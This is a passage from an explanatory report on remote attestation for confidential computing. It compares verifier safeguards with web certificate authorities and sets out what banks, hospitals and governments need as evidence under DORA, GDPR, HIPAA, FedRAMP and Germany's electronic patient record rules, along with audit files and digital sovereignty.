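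In July 2024, DigiCert found that it had left out a required character in one of its checks of who controls a domain. Under these rules, it had to revoke about 83,000 certificates within 24 hours, even if nobody had shown that an attacker had exploited the mistake. Some customers got a few more days.

| Safeguard | Website certificates | Attestation results |
|---|---|---|
| Shared rules for signers | Yes, from the CA/Browser Forum | None with comparable force |
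| Audits | Regular, against those rules | Some, with differing scopes |
| Public logs | Browsers require them | Some logs of software; no general requirement to log results |
| Removal of bad signers | Browser makers remove them for all their users | Each customer has to do it alone |

Existing attestation audits are narrower in scope. Intel advertises an ISO 27001:2022 certificate for its service, but that standard covers how an organisation manages information security, not whether its verifier processes every quote correctly. NCC Group reviewed Google's Confidential Space, including the verifier's interface, but tested a private preview. In 2025, Kolga and Lo announced newer NCC Group results that cover the use of Intel's verifier. DigiCert's website certificates are audited regularly, but no public evidence shows that those audits cover its attestation service.

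Trzupek's demonstration writes an entry to Rekor, a public log for signed software records. A log of results could help the model company notice a machine it had never approved, if each entry identified the deployment. The company would have to watch the log, and its key broker would have to refuse any result that wasn't in it.

Removal is the hardest safeguard to copy from the certificate authority system, where an authority loses its business if the main browsers stop trusting it. If a hospital stops trusting a verifier, the verifier loses only that customer, and its other customers may never learn why. Large buyers could change this by agreeing on a common list of accepted verifiers and the conditions for staying on it.

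### Questions for any verifier

- What exactly do you sign, and how long is it valid?
- Where does each reference value come from, and which ones have you reproduced without the operator's help?
- Can we see and change the whole policy, including any built-in part?
- Do you still issue a token when a check fails, and which field shows the failure?
- Will you give us the original evidence so that we can repeat the checks?
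- Does the result cover the GPUs, and how do you establish that they are attached to this VM?
- Can you reject chips that aren't on our list, and who would supply that list?
- How soon after a manufacturer discloses a flaw do your results reflect it?
- Who can change your software or use your signing key, and which outsiders have examined both?
- Do you log every result in public, and who looks for false ones?
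- If you discover a mistake, how quickly will you withdraw the affected results and tell us?
- Which other services do you depend on, and what happens to our machines when one of them is down?
- Who pays you, and does the operator have any say in what you publish?

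## What banks, hospitals and governments need as evidence

Long after a machine has processed the hospital's notes, a data protection authority may ask how the hospital knew that the cloud operator couldn't read them. A stored "pass" from a verifier will be weak evidence. Most of the laws that such an authority applies set general duties and don't mention attestation, so the hospital has to argue that attestation helps to meet them.

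### What the laws require

| Rules | Duty that attestation could help to meet | Attestation or confidential computing mentioned? |
|---|---|---|
| DORA and its technical standard (EU banks and insurers) | Encrypt data in use where necessary, or process it in a protected environment | No |
| European Banking Authority's outsourcing guidelines, 2019 | Check a provider's security by more than its certificates | No |
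| GDPR, Articles 28 and 32 (personal data in the EU) | Choose processors with sufficient guarantees; test security measures regularly | No |
| EU AI Act, Article 15 (high-risk AI systems) | Protect the system against people who try to alter its behaviour | No |
| HIPAA Security Rule (US health data) | Control access to patient data and guard it against improper changes | No |
| FedRAMP (US federal cloud services) | Verify the integrity of software and firmware | Only as an optional control |
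| gematik's rules for Germany's patient record | Keep the operator out by technical means | Yes, both the TEE and its attestation |

The financial rules come closest to describing confidential computing, though they don't name it. The Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has applied since January 2025 and leaves much of the detail to technical standards. The European Commission's *Article 6 Encryption and cryptographic controls* (2024), part of one such standard, requires a firm's encryption policy to cover data in use "where necessary". If the firm can't encrypt data in use, it must process the data in a separated and protected environment or take equivalent measures.

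Each firm works out what is necessary from its own risk assessment. In December 2025, someone with an older IBM system asked whether DORA requires encryption of data in memory. EIOPA, the EU's insurance supervisor, rejected the question in *3476* (2025), saying the article already specifies this clearly. The article makes clear that the duty exists, but not when it applies.

A bank with an arrangement like the hospital's could argue that a confidential VM encrypts data in use in the processor's memory. Sources disagree about whether the GPU's memory is encrypted, so the bank would be safer describing it as a "separated and protected environment". In both cases the bank has to show that the protection was on, which it can do with attestation. But attestation can't replace the access, inspection and audit rights that DORA requires in contracts for critical functions.

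Under the GDPR, the hospital is the controller, which decides how patient data is used, and the cloud operator is a processor, which handles the data on the hospital's behalf. Article 32 gives encryption as an example of a suitable measure but leaves the choice to the controller. DSK's *Confidential Cloud Computing* (2025), a resolution of Germany's data protection authorities, recommends the technology as an extra layer of defence. The authorities point out that customers can check the protection only if the application passes the attestation on to them, which usually takes special programming. They also want customers to examine the advertising critically and document their conclusions.

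Article 15 of the AI Act covers attempts to tamper with a high-risk system's model or training data. An attested model manifest could show that nobody replaced the weights after the model company approved them, but not whether someone had poisoned the training data earlier.

Under HIPAA, encryption is "addressable", which means a hospital must use it where that is reasonable and appropriate, or document why it isn't and adopt a reasonable alternative. In January 2025, the US health department proposed requiring encryption for data at rest and in transit, but the proposal did not include a separate requirement for data in use.

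FedRAMP, the programme that approves cloud services for US agencies, takes its controls from a catalogue by the standards agency NIST. The catalogue includes "device attestation", which identifies a device by its configuration, for example with a hash. None of NIST's low, moderate and high baselines includes this control, so a provider can be approved without it. In 2025 FedRAMP began piloting a process called 20x that relies more on machine-readable evidence, and attestation results would suit this process well.

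### Germany's patient record

According to the science news service idw, every patient in Germany automatically gets an electronic record unless they object. gematik, the company responsible for the health system's digital network, sets the technical rules. Its draft *Grobkonzept ePA für alle* (2023) requires the servers to process readable medical data inside a TEE that shuts out the operator and its administrators.

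A hardware security module (HSM), a tamper-resistant device for storing keys, does the work of a key broker.

1. The approved software and hardware are registered with the HSM in a process that involves gematik.
2. When a TEE starts, it attests its software and hardware to the HSM, which refuses access if it doesn't recognise either.
3. A doctor or patient logs in. The TEE sends the HSM that person's identity token and a signed permission for one particular record.
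4. The HSM checks both, derives the record's key from a master key and the patient's insurance number, and sends the key to the TEE over a secure channel.
5. The TEE deletes the key when it closes.

The third step is stricter than the model company's broker, because approved software alone can't open a medical record. The hospital could add the same condition to a broker of its own. The drawback of relying on the HSM is that anyone who extracted its master key could derive the keys to every record that depends on it.

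gematik also demands more than Intel and AMD promise. According to its draft, technical measures must prevent anyone with physical access to the hardware from extracting or altering the data. Both companies exclude interposer attacks, so an operator can't meet this requirement with memory encryption alone. The draft doesn't specify the additional measures.

A client first sets up an ordinary TLS connection to the record system, then a second encrypted channel to the TEE behind it (Kurtze, 2025). Reviewers at Graz University of Technology found that an early version of the second channel's protocol allowed identity misbinding, in which the two ends of a connection disagree about who is talking to whom. This weakness is related to the relay and diversion problems in attested TLS. gematik's *Zum Gutachten der TU Graz zur Sicherheitsanalyse der Kernkomponenten der elektronische Patientenakte*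 (2020) includes the review and states that none of the weaknesses allowed a practical attack by itself, and that the reviewers confirmed gematik's corrections. The reviewers examined only the specifications, so they couldn't rule out mistakes in the finished software.

A TEE on the server doesn't protect the computers that connect to it. According to heise online's *Expert opinion on electronic patient files*, one poorly secured system at a doctor's practice is enough to lose data, even the data of people the practice never treated. The experts found no mandatory security requirements for these systems.

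gematik doesn't rely on attestation alone to judge a product. For a gateway to its network, gematik's *Sicherheitsnachweis Highspeed-Konnektor* (2024) calls for a product assessment that covers the TEE and its link to the HSM, as well as a separate assessment of the manufacturer.

Edgeless Systems' *Case study* describes the company's software for the patient record, which has to serve millions of people. It is a vendor's account, but the requirement behind it is public, so it is better evidence of demand than a vendor's survey or press release. When DigiCert announced its outside verifier for Google Cloud, for example, it claimed that regulated organisations increasingly want independent attestation. Help Net Security's report of the announcement, *DigiCert brings independent trust validation to confidential computing environments* (2026), contains no figures.

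### The hospital's file for November

Suppose, using invented figures, that the hospital sends its notes to four AMD machines, each with one GPU. It attests every machine once an hour and after every restart. In a 30-day month, that comes to 2,880 hourly checks and 6 after restarts.

| Time | Event | Checks | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| All month | Hourly checks not listed below | 2,864 | Accepted |
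| 10 November | All machines restart with a new software release | 4 | Accepted |
| 14 November, 02:00 to 04:00 | The verifier can't download AMD's revocation list | 12 | None |
| 21 November | Machine 3 returns from maintenance with old firmware | 5 | Refused |
| 21 November | Machine 3 restarts with the required firmware | 1 | Accepted |

A monthly summary would show that 99.4% of the checks passed. An auditor needs an explanation for the 17 that did not pass and a way to test whether the hospital was right to accept the other 2,869.

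| Item | What the file contains | What the auditor can check |
|---|---|---|
| Raw evidence | Processor and GPU reports, certificates, event logs and nonces | Whether repeating the checks gives the same results |
| Policy | Every version, with the time it took effect | Which rules applied to a given check |
| Reference values | Each hash, its supplier, and the build, audit or log entry behind it | Whether anyone examined the software |
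| Verifier | Its operator, software version and signing key | Whether a bug found later affects the results |
| Time | Timestamps from an outside service | Whether someone put the file together afterwards |
| Exceptions | The reason, the approver, the end time and the notes affected | Whether the risk was acceptable |
| Duties | Who can change the policy, approve exceptions or edit the file | Whether one person could admit a bad machine and hide it |
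| Use | The check on which each batch of notes relied | Which notes a bad machine handled |

The month's raw processor reports take up only 3.4 MB, at 1,184 bytes each. Keeping them allowed the hospital to run the 12 missing checks after the outage on 14 November, once the verifier could download the revocation list again. All 12 passed.

The auditor also has to decide whether the hospital acted properly during the outage. The hospital's rule was to stop sending notes to a machine after two missed checks. At 03:00, the security officer on call let the service continue until 05:00, and 140 notes went out in those two hours. The machines passed later checks, so they were probably fine, but the officer couldn't have known that. The auditor has to judge the decision on what the officer knew at the time, so the file needs the officer's reasons as well as the check results.

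For the release on 10 November, the auditor can check that the new measurement was approved before any machine passed attestation with it. One employee added the measurement to the policy, and another approved it at 09:40 after checking the model company's signature and the public log. The first machine with that measurement passed at 10:05. A pass before 09:40 would have meant that either the verifier was faulty or someone had bypassed the approval.

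Dates are harder to prove than they look. A nonce convinces only the party that chose it, and AMD's report contains no clock time. An auditor who opens the file in January can't tell from the reports alone whether the hospital collected them in November or the night before the audit. The hospital can fix this by calculating each nonce as

nonce = H(r ‖ b)

where H is a hash function, r is a random number that the hospital chooses and keeps, and b is a number that a public randomness service has just published. Nobody could have known b beforehand, so the report can't be older than b. Every midnight, the hospital also has a time-stamping service sign a hash of the day's reports, which shows that they can't be newer than that. This protects the file even if someone later steals a chip's key, because a report forged in January wouldn't be covered by a November timestamp.

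The attestation file could be missing a machine, since it lists only the machines that somebody attested. The auditor can compare it with the operator's invoice. Four machines running for a 30-day month come to 2,880 machine-hours, so a bill for 3,600 would suggest a fifth. But an operator hiding a machine wouldn't bill for it, so the hospital's own record of where it sent each batch matters more. A US hospital should plan to keep these records for six years, the period HIPAA sets for required security documentation.

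### SOC 2, ISO 27001 and attestation

Cloud providers usually answer security questions with a SOC 2 report or an ISO 27001 certificate. Accountants call a SOC 2 report an "attestation report", meaning that it contains an auditor's signed opinion. A contract that promises "annual attestation" may therefore require only a yearly audit report, not attestation of the hardware.

| | SOC 2 Type 2 report | ISO 27001 certificate | Remote attestation |
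|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | Whether the provider's security controls worked | How an organisation manages information security, within a stated scope | The measured hardware and software of one machine |
| Period | A past period, often 6 to 12 months | Three years, with yearly follow-up audits | Mostly the state at launch, confirmed at each check |
| Who checks | An accounting firm that the provider pays | A certification body that the provider pays | The hospital's verifier, or one that it chooses |
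| Method | Documents, interviews and samples | Documents, interviews and samples | Signatures and hashes for every machine checked |
| What it can miss | Machines outside the sample; changes after the period | Everything outside the scope; lapses on a particular server | Staff, buildings, unmeasured files, later break-ins and physical attacks |

The scope of a certificate can be narrow. SAP (2026) announced an ISO 27001 certificate for the physical infrastructure of its German data centres, based on a method from Germany's cybersecurity agency, the BSI. It covers physical protection, environmental safeguards and the running of the buildings, but not the software on the servers. SAP lists other certificates for its cloud service, including SOC 2 Type 2.

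That narrow certificate may be the more useful one for a customer who already uses attestation. Attestation can't show whether anyone has tampered with the memory bus, but an auditor who has inspected the building can give some evidence of who gets near the racks. But general audits of physical security are unlikely to include a search for interposers. The hospital could ask the operator to have its SOC 2 auditor check who opened each server during the audit period and whether a second person inspected the memory modules afterwards.

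### What attestation can't settle

DSK rejects the claim that confidential computing gives the customer full control over the processing. The operator still controls availability and can delete data unlawfully.

The hospital also needs a HIPAA contract with its cloud provider, even if the provider stores only encrypted patient data and has no key. The US health department's 2016 cloud guidance treats such a provider as a "business associate", a company that needs this contract. The same reasoning would very probably apply to the operator of a confidential VM.

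Jurisdiction is less settled, so a hospital shouldn't base a transfer to another country on attestation alone. In 2021, the European Data Protection Board could not think of any effective technical safeguard for transfers to cloud providers that need readable data in countries where the authorities' powers go too far. A hospital could argue that with a TEE the provider itself never needs readable data. But DSK assumes that a cloud operator can in principle gain access, for example if it has to let a third party reach the hardware or hand over keys.

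Attestation doesn't show whether the hospital is allowed to use the data. The model company's program could keep patients' notes to train its next model, and every check would still pass if the program's hash were on the approved list, even though the notes were collected for treatment. Someone has to read the code and compare it with the hospital's legal basis for using the notes. Attestation also doesn't show whether the summaries are good enough to use, so a doctor has to judge that.

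IONOS, a German cloud company, offers confidential VMs on AMD processors and leaves its customers to run the attestation service. IT-Administrator's *IONOS verschlüsselt Cloud-VMs auch im Betrieb* reports that IONOS calls the technology only one protective measure and says users remain responsible for compliance.

### Digital sovereignty

Governments often want digital sovereignty as well as secrecy. Sovereignty usually means that a country can keep using, and preferably also build, the technology it depends on. *Impuls zur Stärkung digitaler Souveränität in Deutschland und Europa* (Köhler-Geib, Plattner and Sinemus, 2026), co-written by BSI president Claudia Plattner, includes both abilities in its definition.

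The BSI is among those who doubt that confidential computing delivers this by itself, according to SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw*, a summary of an article in The Register. One reason is the technology's dependence on identity and key-management services, which a BSI spokesperson mentioned.

In SAP's *From Policy Debate to Practice* (2026), Thomas Caspers, vice president of Germany's cybersecurity agency, the BSI, describes sovereignty as the ability to act. He asks whether data centres will stay in operation, qualified staff will be available and supply chains are secure. The BSI has also advised Amazon on its separate European cloud. According to *AWS European Sovereign Cloud startet* (2026), the BSI wants that cloud to have independent staff who are all EU citizens, barriers that keep user data from leaving the EU, and protection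 against remote control or shut-off, including through updates. Attestation could reveal an unapproved update to measured software, and key release could help keep data in the EU, but neither would supply the staff or prevent a shut-off.

Caspers says that C3A, the BSI's catalogue of criteria for cloud autonomy, has no direct regulatory effect. Heise online's *Criticism of BSI framework* reports that CISPE, an association of European cloud providers, considers C3A too lenient because it still allows large US providers as subcontractors.

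eco's *Trust is good, confidential computing is better*, from a German internet industry association, presents confidential computing as a way to meet data protection requirements and strengthen sovereignty. ap Verlag's *Der Schlüssel zu souveräner und vertrauenswürdiger KI in der öffentlichen Verwaltung* adds that it would make public bodies less dependent on individual providers. Both are promotional, but their argument has some merit. A hospital that runs its own verifier and key broker can move its encrypted data to another operator and release the keys there. The old operator can't read the data left on its disks, which removes one reason for the hospital to stay.

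The processor is a harder problem. BMDS's *Franco-German Joint Paper on Digital Sovereignty* counts semiconductors among Europe's critical dependencies. France's SecNumCloud certificate is designed to shield cloud services from foreign law, but Techzine's *Europe's sovereign cloud has a blind spot* notes that it doesn't certify the processor. Techzine's further claim that a 2024 US surveillance law obliges Intel and AMD to give intelligence agencies access seems too strong. The law extended to service providers with access to communications equipment, and a chipmaker doesn't obviously have such access once it has sold the chip.

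ANSSI, the agency behind SecNumCloud, takes a position close to the BSI's. It finds that confidential computing can't by itself meet section 19.6 of the SecNumCloud requirements, which covers protection from non-European law. It also considers the technology too weak against targeted attacks by a hostile administrator. Customers who face that threat should avoid shared machines run by a provider they can't trust, and use confidential computing as additional protection on dedicated hardware.

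Attestation also makes its users dependent on the chip maker. If Intel stopped supplying its revocation lists and rating tables to Europe, by choice or under a government order, the processors would keep working, but the last downloaded copies would expire within about a month. A hospital whose verifier enforces the expiry dates would then reject all its Intel machines, including those in a European company's data centre.
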